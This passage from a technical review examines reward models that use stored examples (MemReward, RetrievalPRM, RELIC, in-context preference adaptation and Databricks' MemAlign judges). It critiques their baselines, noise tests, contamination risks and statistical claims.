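The figure "20% of the labels" also leaves out the validation labels. Of the 5,546 training questions, 1,108 have labels, but every method also used the labels of 2,217 validation questions to choose the best version of the policy. A developer with only 1,108 labels would have to set some of them aside for this.

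### What the baselines can and cannot do

Label propagation, an older graph method, fixes the values of the labelled nodes and repeatedly sets every other node to the average of its neighbours until the values settle. In a chain of four questions with the first labelled 1 and the last labelled 0, the middle two settle at 2/3 and 1/3. The method has no learned parameters, and it improved on training with labelled data alone by just 0.30 points.

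As Luo and colleagues describe it, the nearest-neighbour vote compares only questions, so all eight rollouts for a question get the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. Label propagation seems to have the same weakness because it runs on the same graph of questions. Comparisons with these baselines therefore give little evidence on whether a graph network is better than a simpler memory. A fairer baseline would look for similar stored rollouts, as ALEC does, and could give different rewards to different answers.

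In one of the paper's examples, the question asks how many days 12 pints of juice last somebody who drinks three cups a day. The policy got it right in five of eight rollouts. Only 19 of the 56 rollouts for the question's seven nearest stored questions were correct, so a vote among them would label all eight new rollouts wrong. MemReward's network instead gave the five correct rollouts probabilities of 0.58 to 0.77 and the three wrong ones less than 0.05.

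The fine-tuned classifier is the closest thing to a plain reward model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the labelled rollouts to predict correctness, which improved the 1.5B policy by 0.57 points and the 3B policy by 0.05. They don't report how accurate the classifier was or how carefully they tuned it.

The self-training baseline uses the policy's confidence in its answers to choose which unlabelled rollouts get a reward. It did worse than training without the unlabelled questions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error in a reward matters more than how often errors occur, and that errors the policy can learn to trigger do the most damage. Confidence-based rewards are prone to such errors because a policy can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

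### How accurate are the predictions?

On test questions, MemReward's network judged 83.8% of rollouts correctly, compared with 77.5% for the nearest-neighbour vote and 73.5% for a network without a graph. The precision and recall that Luo and colleagues report for the validation questions imply that only about 24% of those rollouts were correct, so a model that labelled every rollout incorrect would be right about 76% of the time. If the test rollouts were similar, the nearest-neighbour vote was barely better than that baseline, and the network without a graph was worse.

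While the 3B policy trained, the network's accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 77.3%. The researchers take this as evidence that the predictions remain reliable as the policy changes. But the trained policy answered 77% of test questions correctly, so late in training a model that labeled every rollout correct might have done about as well. Accuracy within each group of eight rollouts would be a better measure, since GRPO only compares rewards within a group.

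### Which parts matter

In separate ablations on the 3B policy, replacing the graph with a network that uses only the question lowered the question-answering score from 75.6 to 72.0. Treating all edges as the same kind lowered the mathematics score from 80.1 to 76.4, and removing the reasoning nodes lowered the programming score from 63.0 to 58.0.

All three weakened versions scored below labelled-only training in those categories (75.1, 77.4 and 64.7, averaged in the same way), so training on poor predictions can be worse than using none. The full method also scored below labelled-only training on programming, where its predictions were least accurate. Most of its gain on this model came from mathematics.

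### New datasets, new domains and human preferences

Luo and colleagues tested the method on three further datasets, covering competition mathematics and questions about social situations and everyday physics, without giving the graph network any of their labels. They also tried other base models and other sources of reward. The last three rows of the table use the 3B Qwen model.

| Setting | Labelled part only | MemReward | All labels | Gap closed |
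|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, Llama-3.2-3B | 67.41 | 70.05 | 72.91 | 48% |
| Ten datasets, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.62 | 77.62 | 79.39 | 63% |
| Three held-out datasets, Qwen 1.5B | 58.81 | 62.81 | 63.56 | 84% |
| Three held-out datasets, Qwen 3B | 64.44 | 66.96 | 67.19 | 92% |
| TruthfulQA, graded by a judge | 36.73 | 39.59 | 44.90 | 35% |
| HotpotQA, graded by overlap with the answer | 39.42 | 42.10 | 47.17 | 35% |
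| Chatbot Arena, human preferences | 57.33 | 59.00 | 63.00 | 29% |

The held-out results look the best, but it isn't clear what they measure. The researchers say in one place that no method trained on these datasets, but in another they describe attaching held-out questions to the graph during policy training and predicting rewards for them. If the first description is right, the test shows how well the trained policy transfers to new questions, and the reward model plays no part in it. If the second is right, the test shows that the reward model works on unfamiliar questions. The score also depends on the number of links per question. It was 65.26 with three, 66.96 with seven and 66.22 with ten.

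In a cleaner test, the graph network was trained on question answering alone and then used to reward a policy on mathematics, and vice versa. It judged 84.4% of the mathematics rollouts correctly, not far below the 87.1% it reached with mathematics labels. On question answering it reached 82.5%, slightly more than with question-answering labels. The resulting policies scored 80.79 on mathematics and 76.80 on question answering, a little higher than the 80.15 and 75.64 that MemReward's 3B policy averaged with a fifth of each domain's labels, although that policy had to learn all three domains at once.

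Stored questions about science and common sense seem unlikely to give a network much information about arithmetic. A cue that works in any subject, such as agreement among the eight answers, would explain the transfer more easily.

Chatbot Arena is the only test of human preferences. For each item, the policy sees two responses to a conversation and has to say which one a person preferred, and MemReward predicts whether the policy's choice matches the person's. The policy was right 57.33% of the time with 150 labelled pairs, 59.00% when MemReward was added, and 63.00% with all 750 labels. MemReward's gain of 1.67 points is seven or eight of the 450 test pairs, and the margin of error on a single score is about 4.5 points. This is weak evidence that the method helps with preferences, and the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.

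### The noise test

In the most informative experiment, reported in an appendix, Luo and colleagues used the 1.5B policy, kept the true rewards unchanged, and flipped each predicted reward at random with a fixed probability.

To see what this should do, write TPR for the share of correct rollouts that get a reward and FPR for the share of wrong ones that do. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under a simplified model of GRPO the direction of learning depends only on the sign of

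$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The policy improves when J is positive, gets worse when J is negative, and drifts without learning when J is zero. In their experiments, which trained a 3B Qwen model to write Python, the direction of change also reversed at J = 0. Flipping rewards with probability p turns TPR into p + (1 − 2p) TPR and does the same to FPR, so J, the difference between them, becomes (1 − 2p) J, which is zero at p = 50%.

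| Predictions flipped | Share of J that remains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 68.10 |
| 30% | 40% | 67.38 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.09 |
| 70% | −40% | 58.10 |
| 90% | −80% | 47.10 |
| Unlabelled questions left out | | 62.72 |

With half the predictions flipped, each predicted reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards deliberately. In its example, four rollouts get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1 regardless of which rollouts are correct. A policy trained with true rewards on a fifth of its questions and random rewards on the rest should perform about as well as one trained on the labelled fifth alone.

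When its predictions contained no information, MemReward still scored 67.09, which is 4.37 points above labelled-only training and higher than every baseline in the comparison. The full method gains 5.38 points over labelled-only training, so about 81% of the gain remains. Only the other 1.01 points seem to depend on the graph network's predictions being correct.

Luo and colleagues present this as robustness to errors. They attribute it to the true rewards, which keep training on course, and to GRPO's comparison of rollouts within a group, which limits the effect of isolated mistakes. But the labelled-only policy has the same true rewards and scores 62.72. They also acknowledge that the group comparison helps only while the predictions remain informative, and at 50% the predictions aren't informative.

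The predictions contain information, since flipping 90% of them drops the score 15.6 points below labelled-only training, whereas flipping uninformative predictions would do no harm. The network can evidently tell some correct rollouts from wrong ones within a group, but this ability seems to add little to what the policy learns from the labelled questions.

### Where else the gain could come from

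Besides using predicted rewards, MemReward trains on five times as many questions as labelled-only training. All the training runs use the same settings, 410 steps with 128 questions each, so the labelled-only policy apparently went through its 1,108 questions about 47 times, and MemReward went through its 5,546 about nine times. Heavy repetition can teach a policy the quirks of a small set of questions, so the unlabelled questions may help simply by reducing repetition. The drift penalty also applies to the unlabelled questions, which would hold the policy closer to its starting point. Choosing the version that does best on validation questions would limit the damage from repetition but might not remove it.

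Another possibility, specific to Qwen models, is that the gain comes from benchmark problems already in the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) mainly attributes a surge in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores under random rewards to such problems. On newly generated calculations, random rewards produced either no gain or small, unstable gains, apparently from learning the answer format. In MemReward's experiments, three mathematics datasets account for about 83% of the 1.5B model's gain. Two of these, GSM8K and MATH, are old public benchmarks, and the third, GSM-Symbolic, consists of GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed. MemReward reports only overall scores for the noise test, so we can't tell whether the coin-toss gain was also concentrated in mathematics.

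The gains of 2.64 and 3.00 points on the two Llama models suggest that a peculiarity of Qwen doesn't fully explain the results. But the researchers didn't repeat the noise test on the Llama models, which may be less tolerant of noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had their rewards flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

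Chance could also account for part of the pattern. The noise scores have no measure of spread, but six ordinary MemReward runs on the 1.5B model had a standard deviation of 1.62 points. If each noise score comes from one run, the true drop in score from replacing the predictions with coin tosses could be anywhere from −3.5 to 5.5 points, which just includes the whole gain of 5.38. A drop that large is less likely because the score at 30% noise also barely moved.

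Several runs at 50% noise on the 3B model and a Llama model, with scores for each dataset, would settle most of this. A simpler control would give every rollout of an unlabelled question the same reward, so that those questions contribute only the drift penalty. If the 1.5B model trained this way also scored about 67, a developer could get most of the benefit without building a graph.

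## Does showing a reward model retrieved examples help on unfamiliar material?

ALEC uses a fixed averaging rule to turn stored cases into a score. A developer can instead put the retrieved cases in the reward model's input as in-context examples and let the language model do the scoring. The cases can then come from a subject or language that the reward model handles better than the one it has to judge.

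### How examples in the input change a score

A language model computes the embedding of a response from all the text that comes before it. If c is the retrieved text, the score becomes u · h(c, x, y) instead of u · h(x, y), so retrieval can change a response's score without changing any weights.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse the simplest network that can use examples this way, a single layer that compares the items in its input. Each example is a preference pair. Write d_i for the difference between its two embeddings and z_i for its label, which is +1 or −1 depending on which response the person chose. For a new pair with difference d, the network predicts

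$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \; d_i \cdot U d\Big)$$

where N is the number of examples and U is a learned matrix that determines which differences count as similar. Suppose U multiplies everything by 10. One example has the difference (0.4, −0.4, 0) and the label +1, and another has (0.2, 0.1, −0.3) and −1. If the new pair has the difference (0.3, −0.1, 0.1), the sum is (1.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.7, and the probability is 67%. Reversing both labels would make it 33%.

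So this network takes a vote weighted by similarity, much as ALEC does. A full-size reward model has dozens of layers and may not compute anything like a vote. If it doesn't, retrieved examples may help it no more than random ones.

### RetrievalPRM: similar questions and similar steps

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it can locate the step where the reasoning goes wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents one called RetrievalPRM. It reads a question and the solution so far, then writes "+" or "−" for the latest step. The step's score is the probability of "+" when those are the only options.

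Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In a question shift, the problems change, as when a reward model trained on school and university problems has to judge Olympiad solutions. In a step shift, a different language model writes the solutions. On one puzzle about sums of pairs of numbers, GPT-4o reasoned through the sums, Qwen-72B set up equations, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5B tried numbers and got it wrong. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's solutions may misjudge the other two styles.

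RetrievalPRM looks for help with both:

1. A small network, Sentence-BERT, embeds the new question and every stored question. A standard technique, principal component analysis, shortens the embeddings to the directions in which they vary most.
2. RetrievalPRM puts the stored questions with the highest cosine similarity at the start of the input, along with their labelled solutions.
3. It gathers the solutions to a somewhat larger group of similar questions and searches them for steps that resemble the one it has to judge.
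4. It inserts those steps and their labels just before the new step.

Searching for steps only within similar questions saves time and avoids some false matches. For example, p might stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another, so two steps about p could look alike but be unrelated.

In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, the new question is how many seconds there are in 5.5 minutes, and a retrieved question is the same except that it uses 7.8 minutes. The stored solution correctly uses multiplication by 60 but gives the result as 46, and that step is labeled "−". The instructions tell the model to answer on its own if the examples don't help.

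The model's weights are fixed only during use. Before that, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with retrieved examples in the input, on PRM800K, a set of human-labelled solution steps for problems from the MATH dataset. The store holds PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, which has machine-made labels for MATH and GSM8K. Since PRM800K is in both the training data and the store, the closest match to a training question could be the question itself, which would teach the model to copy labels. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they prevented this.

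### What retrieval added on each benchmark

In ProcessBench, the test they used, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. Accuracies of 64.7% and 88.1%, for example, give an F1 of 74.6. The table includes a published model with the same base model and training data.

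| Version | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model, no retrieval | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Own model, no retrieval | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Similar questions only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both (RetrievalPRM) | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

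RetrievalPRM beats the published model by 9.3 points on average. Zhu and colleagues' own training without retrieval accounts for 3.4 of those points, and retrieval adds the other 5.9.

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their model's lead over other process reward models grows with the difficulty of the benchmark. But compared with the same model without retrieval, the gain is largest on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark (9.0 points), and smallest on MATH (3.6). This is probably because the training data covered MATH, so retrieval had less to add there, whereas the model did not train on GSM8K problems but could retrieve them from the store. On the two Olympiad-level benchmarks, which neither the training data nor the store covers, the gains were 4.4 and 6.4 points. These gains are better evidence for unfamiliar material, because the GSM8K gain might depend on near-duplicates in the store, and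 the paper describes no check for them.

Retrieving similar questions made the model more accurate on all four benchmarks, both on solutions with an error and on solutions without one. Adding similar steps raised the average F1 by only another 0.8. The share of errors the model found rose by 3 to 10 points, but the share of correct solutions it wrongly rejected rose by 7 to 12 points, so much of the change came from the model judging more strictly. This helps on Omni-MATH, where about three quarters of the solutions contain an error, but slightly lowers the overall share of correct verdicts on GSM8K.

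Accuracy fell slightly when the input included three retrieved questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the input became too long or that the third match was less relevant. They also describe the examples as a warm-up that helps regardless of their number. If warming up is the main benefit, random questions should help too, but the researchers didn't test them.

The paper acknowledges that questions with similar wording may need quite different mathematics, a difference Sentence-BERT can't detect. Some larger models also did well without retrieval. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 as a judge.

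### RELIC: training the retriever

A developer can train a retriever, the part that selects the examples, instead of using a ready-made network to find similar text. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) did this for Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with few labelled preferences. Reward models can be badly wrong in such languages. For a question in Bodo about hotwiring cars, one model scored an unsafe answer higher (−2.45) than a safer one (−3.64), although it ranked the English and Hindi versions correctly.

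RELIC's store holds 5,000 examples in each of nine better-resourced languages, including Hindi and Bengali. Each example is a question, one response and a label of good or bad, so nobody has to collect two responses to the same question. RELIC uses only languages whose average embedding is close to that of the target language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the similarities, so with nine candidates normally only the closest language remains.

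The retriever consists of two networks, φ for the new text and ψ for stored examples, and it measures relevance by the dot product of their outputs. Its training uses 1,000 labelled responses in the target language. For each one, RELIC does the following:

1. It finds the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones, and forms all 625 combinations of one good and one bad.
2. It puts each combination into the reward model's input in turn and records the score of the target-language response.
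3. If that response is good, the best combination is the one that gives it the highest score. If it is bad, the best combination gives it the lowest.
4. It adjusts φ and ψ to make the best combination more relevant than the others.

If a is the labelled response, e a combination and ẽ the best one, the last step minimises

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\varphi(a)\cdot\psi(\tilde e)}}{\sum_{e} e^{\varphi(a)\cdot\psi(e)}}$$

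If there were only three combinations, with a relevance of 2 for the best one and 1 and 0 for the others, the loss would be 0.41. The reward model's own weights never change.

### RELIC's results by language and model

Ghosal and colleagues machine-translated three English preference datasets (HH-RLHF, WebGPT and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF) and checked the translations by hand. They tested two published reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 700 items per language and dataset. The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent, first without examples and then with RELIC's.

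| Language and reward model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo, 8B | 54.3 → 64.3 | 50.3 → 62.9 | 51.7 → 57.9 |
| Bodo, 3B | 53.2 → 62.7 | 51.2 → 65.9 | 54.6 → 67.4 |
| Santali, 8B | 43.8 → 67.9 | 61.0 → 66.3 | 45.9 → 60.3 |
| Santali, 3B | 51.9 → 65.5 | 56.4 → 67.4 | 53.3 → 61.7 |
| Manipuri, 8B | 47.9 → 62.8 | 59.3 → 68.3 | 48.9 → 62.5 |
| Manipuri, 3B | 53.7 → 59.9 | 51.1 → 63.5 | 46.5 → 59.7 |
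| Odia, 8B | 62.5 → 77.7 | 50.1 → 67.4 | 53.2 → 65.9 |
| Odia, 3B | 52.3 → 69.9 | 56.2 → 66.1 | 54.8 → 65.3 |

The abstract highlights RELIC's accuracy gains on Bodo of 12.81% over using no examples and 10.13% over the best earlier way of selecting them. These are percentage points from the 3B model on WebGPT, where accuracy was 54.61% without examples, 57.29% with EPR, an earlier trained retriever, and 67.42% with RELIC. The relative gains are 23% and 18%. The 10.13-point lead is unusually large: in the other five tests on Bodo, RELIC beat the best alternative by 2.2 to 5.6 points.

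Averaged over all 24 tests, accuracy was 52.7% without examples, 51.7% with random ones, 55.3% with the most similar ones according to an untrained network, 56.7% with EPR and 65.0% with RELIC. Random examples didn't help, so RELIC's gain can't come merely from showing the model the format of the task. In an ablation with the 8B model on PKU-SafeRLHF, adding either the ranking objective or the examples from other languages raised average accuracy from 57.8% to just over 64%, and adding both raised it to 68.1%.

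### What RELIC's retriever may have learned

It is less clear that the reward model learned anything from the examples. RELIC retrieves examples separately for each response in a test pair, so the model scores the two responses with different text in front of them, and Bradley-Terry scores for different inputs aren't necessarily comparable. Training also rewards the retriever for choosing text that raises the scores of good responses and lowers the scores of bad ones. The retriever could learn to recognise a bad Bodo response by itself and then retrieve whatever tends to lower scores, in which case the scores would mostly reflect the retriever's judgement.

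This would still be a legitimate way to get better scores, because the retriever doesn't have the test labels. But a small classifier trained on the same 1,000 labelled responses might do as well without a store or a reward model. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test such a classifier or fine-tune the reward models on those responses.

The researchers don't say whether they kept translations of the test items out of the example store. If it held a Hindi version of a Bodo test response with its label, RELIC may have had the answer. Also, since the test only makes the language unfamiliar, the obvious alternative for a developer with a decent translation system is to translate the Bodo text into English and score that, which needs no examples.

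### In-Context Reward Adaptation: unfamiliar people

Sun and colleagues use in-context examples for people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. The examples are the new person's own choices, so the method does no retrieval. It represents each person by weights θ, one for each feature of a response, which the network must infer from the examples.

They prove that the one-layer network above can't always do this, even with unlimited examples. What it extracts from a person's choices is the average

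$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d \cdot \theta)\; d\,\big]$$

and the function tanh flattens out at 1, so strong preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose someone weights courtesy at 4 and brevity at 1, and each example pair differs by one unit in just one of them. The averages are then in proportion to 0.964 and 0.462, which makes courtesy look about twice as important as brevity instead of four times. Now offer this person a reply that is three units briefer but one unit less courteous. The true difference in score is 3 − 4 = −1, so they would probably reject it. A network that treats the two features alike would calculate 3 × 0.462 − 0.964 = 0.42 and predict that they accept it.

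Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long people take to choose. They assume a standard model of decisions in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when their preference is stronger. If the average choice is E[z] and the average time is E[t], then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = 2\, d \cdot \theta$$

This ratio is 2 for a score difference of 1 and 8 for a difference of 4, so the flattening disappears. Computing the ratio requires averages over several people who have the same preferences and answer the same question.

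The claim that adaptation from choices alone is impossible even for expressive networks goes further than the proof, which covers one layer with a fixed linear readout. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, enough varied choices determine a person's weights, and PAL fits its weights for new users from choices alone.

The researchers tested the idea with simulated people and with an existing experiment in which 42 participants chose between pairs of foods. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they trained for the task. In the simulation, "new" people had different preferences from the people in the training data. In the food experiment, they were participants left out of the training data.

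| Test | Choices only, familiar | Choices only, new | With response times, familiar | With response times, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 92.5 | 69.4 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Food, 4 examples | 60.6 | 58.1 | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| Food, 8 examples | 67.9 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| Food, 16 examples | 67.5 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 70.5 |

Response times nearly closed the gap between familiar and new people in the simulation, which uses the researchers' own model of decisions. On the food choices, the gain for new people grew from 2.4 points with 4 examples to 7.4 with 16. But the inputs were five numbers calculated from each participant's own food ratings, so the study provides little evidence about free-text responses. The time it takes to compare two long answers also depends on reading speed, and Sun and colleagues concede that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

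### Which studies tried random examples

The three methods face quite different kinds of novelty, and only one study includes the random-example control described earlier.

| Method | Examples | New at test time | Random examples tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetrievalPRM | Mathematical solutions with a label on every step | Harder questions and solutions by other models | No |
| RELIC | Labelled responses in a related language | The language | Yes, and they didn't help |
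| In-Context Reward Adaptation | The new person's choices and response times | The person's preferences | No, because it doesn't retrieve |

RetrievalPRM and RELIC both depend to some extent on the reward model using the examples' labels. Showing the model random examples doesn't test this, because it could take the topic or style from an example and ignore whether it was marked good or bad.

### Does the reward model use the labels?

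In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models (Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B) with a simulated user's past preference pairs in the input, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those pairs. The swapped labels describe a user with the opposite tastes, so a model that follows the labels should usually reverse its prediction. On average, only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed.

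The models did use the examples. On a dataset where users favour different qualities in a response, adding the examples raised Qwen's accuracy on its training pairs from 48% to 97%. On unseen pairs, it reached only 53%, compared with 50% for a plain reward model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts in the history, such as which questions a user had asked before. Because each user's history is paired with that user's choices, a model can memorise which answers go with which history. This is a risk for any method that trains on retrieved examples, including RetrievalPRM.

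Their own method, P-TTT, takes the examples out of the input and writes them into a small set of temporary weights for each user. If k is the network's internal representation of a response, the examples change the response's score by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_i \big(k_i^{+} - k_i^{-}\big) \cdot k$$

where the plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected responses in each past pair. This has nearly the same form as the effect of an ordinary training step, which Razin and colleagues worked out, but it needs no slow retraining. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the adjustment exactly, and in the tests it changed 78% of initially correct predictions. Qwen's accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset rose to 75%, and scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than with the examples in the input. The users were simulated, and their tastes may be clearer than those of real people.

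In-context examples can do better than this if training prepares the model for them. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model called ICRM on inputs that each contained 1 to 16 preference pairs sampled from the training data. When they gave it examples that favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, it followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs. The result may differ from Wang and colleagues' because the base models were larger (3 and 4 billion weights), or because the examples all reflected one standard instead of an individual's taste.

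ICRM's training also discourages certainty when examples are few. The loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a 92% chance with one example and a 99.4% chance with 16. Hong and colleagues checked whether the model responds in proportion to mixed evidence. If 30% of the examples have reversed labels, the model would ideally follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. With 16 examples, the average error was 13 percentage points when training discouraged certainty and 25 when it did not.

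On RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, code and mathematics, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. Hong and colleagues drew the examples at random from the same subject area as the test, so a large gain is possible without similarity search when the whole store is relevant. But the best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 70.2% without any examples or labels from the benchmark, and giving the ordinary models the same examples didn't improve them. ICRM therefore needed dozens of labelled examples to catch up with an ordinary reward model on ordinary preferences. Its advantage is that a developer can change the standard without retraining.

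Hong and colleagues also trained a policy on mathematics with ICRM, using eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples, none of them from the training problems. The policy answered 53.8% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained with a plain reward model and 50.4% for one trained with a checker that had the right answers. A policy trained with a second version of ICRM, which had a stronger penalty on certainty, scored 50.2%. With 500 questions, the margin of error for each score is about 4.4 points, so the four policies may be equally good.

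## Can a judge improve by storing written rules and corrected mistakes?

The examples that RetrievalPRM and RELIC retrieve come with only a label, and the label-swapping tests suggest that a model can largely ignore labels in its input. An expert who corrects a judge can also explain the mistake. MemAlign, which the software company Databricks released in 2026, stores these explanations as general rules and the corrected cases as examples. It then puts both in the judge's input, without changing the judge's weights.

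### From an expert's comment to a new verdict

Databricks' post introducing *MemAlign* describes a customer who complains about two subscription charges in one month. The support bot replies that the second charge appeared because the customer updated their payment method, and that it will be reversed automatically within five to seven business days. The judge approves because the reply answers the question, explains the cause and gives a timeline. The expert rejects it as correct but too cold, and says it should open with reassurance and end with an offer of support.

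MemAlign turns the comment into stored material and uses it as follows:

1. A language model reads the case and the comment and writes a general rule. Here the rule might be that replies to complaints should acknowledge the customer's frustration before explaining the cause.
2. MemAlign adds the rule to one store, called semantic memory.
3. It adds the case itself, with the expert's verdict, to a second store, called episodic memory. This store mainly holds cases that the judge got wrong.
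4. For each new reply, MemAlign gives the judge its original instructions, every stored rule and the five most similar stored cases.

Suppose the next customer complains about a late parcel and the bot replies with only a tracking number. The old judge might approve again. The new judge reads the rule and probably the double-charge case too, since that customer was also complaining. The rule and the case are both reasons to reject the reply.

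A badly worded rule can do more damage than a bad stored case, because the rule is part of the input for every verdict, while the case influences only verdicts on similar material. If the rule above applied to all replies instead of only replies to complaints, the judge might start rejecting one-line answers about opening hours. Databricks criticises hand-written instructions because they run into limits on input length and accumulate contradictions, and a growing list of rules could have the same problems.

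The rules are at least easy to check. The documentation for MLflow, an open-source toolkit that includes the method, shows how to print them (*MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*). A person can then spot a wrong rule, but can't tell which rule led to a particular verdict.

### The comparison with prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser rewrites a judge's instructions by trial and error until the judge agrees better with labelled cases. Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt optimisers (MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA) on five kinds of judgement: correctness of answers, faithfulness to a source, safety, preference pairs, and ten finer criteria such as the use of humour. Every judge ran on GPT-4.1-mini and learned from 50 examples per dataset. Databricks tested the judges on the remaining examples and ran each experiment three times.

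On the examples they had learned from, MemAlign's judges often exceeded 90% accuracy, while the optimisers' judges often levelled off in the 70s or 80s. On unseen examples, MemAlign was better at judging the correctness of answers and about as good as the optimisers on everything else, including preference pairs. These are the developer's own results.

MemAlign's lead on familiar examples doesn't show that it generalizes, because when a judge scores a case already in its store, the closest match is the case itself, together with the expert's verdict. The stored verdict is useful if the same cases keep coming back, since the judge won't repeat a corrected mistake. On new cases, it is fairer to say that MemAlign matches the optimisers at a much lower cost.

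Databricks also claims that quality keeps improving as feedback accumulates, without a new round of optimisation. It timed the method on up to 1,000 examples but tested quality on no more than 50.

Databricks compared written comments with labels on a single criterion, whether a model interprets industry jargon correctly. Comments had a slight advantage with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed after that. This result is much weaker than the claim that one comment can convey a rule that would otherwise take dozens of labelled examples.

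The savings in time and money are clearer. For the ten finer criteria, learning from up to 50 examples took MemAlign about 40 seconds and $0.03, compared with 9 to 85 minutes and $1 to $5 for the optimisers. But searching the store adds 0.8 to 1 second to every verdict, so if the verdicts run one after another, the time saved is lost after roughly 500 to 6,300 verdicts, depending on the optimiser. Policy training needs far more verdicts than that. Each MemReward training run, for example, involved about 420,000 rollouts. None of the studies of MemAlign trained a policy with it.

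MLflow still labels the method experimental, although Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* describes it as the default. The Databricks guide recommends 50 to 100 labelled cases, at least 30% of them negative, and says the process improves agreement with people by 30 to 50%. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* says instead that it cuts false positives and negatives by 30 to 50%. The claim about errors is more plausible, because if a judge agrees with experts on 80% of cases, halving its errors raises agreement to 90%, while a 30% relative improvement in agreement would take it past 100%. Neither guide describes the experiment behind its figure.

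### Fifty notebooks and nine criteria

The most detailed test comes from Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*. Genie Code is a Databricks assistant that writes machine-learning notebooks (documents that combine code, results and explanations). They built nine judges, one for each criterion, and had experts grade 50 notebooks from 1 to 3 with a short justification. For each criterion, they measured the average distance between the judge's grade and the expert's.

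They divided the notebooks into four parts and scored each part with judges that had learned from the other three, so each judge learned from 37 or 38 notebooks and scored 12 or 13 new ones. The table gives the average error for the criteria with the most detailed results. The last column shows the error when the judge had the rules but no stored cases.

| Criterion | Before | Rules and cases | Rules only |
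|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Using trained models | 0.562 | 0.125 | gain of 0.294, not significant |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.455, no gain |
| Exploring the data | 0.407 | 0.537 | not reported |
| Logging experiments | 0.062 | slightly worse, not significant | 0.396 |

MemAlign cut the error by 74%, 78% and 89% on the three criteria where the judges had been furthest from the experts. On the fourth-worst criterion, data exploration, the error rose by 0.130, though this could be due to chance. Four other criteria already had errors of 0.10 or less, so they had little room to improve.

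The 89% drop in error is based on few notebooks. Grades are whole numbers, so errors of 0.474 and 0.053 fit either 19 notebooks, with the total disagreement falling from nine points to one, or 38, with a fall from 18 points to two. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. Nosov and colleagues calculated them by drawing notebooks at random, with replacement, and recalculating the error 10,000 times. They describe drawing 100 notebooks each time from a set of 50. The usual procedure draws 50, which would make the intervals about 40% wider. The gain on training models is probably large enough to hold up even with wider intervals.

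For reward models, it matters more whether the judges got better at ranking. Nosov and colleagues found that the original judges were too generous. If a judge grades every notebook one point too high, its average error is 1, but it still ranks the notebooks perfectly. Stored corrections that made it one point stricter would remove the error without changing its pairwise accuracy.

The measure that Databricks used for numeric grades in its earlier comparison, the concordance correlation coefficient, has the same property:

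$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

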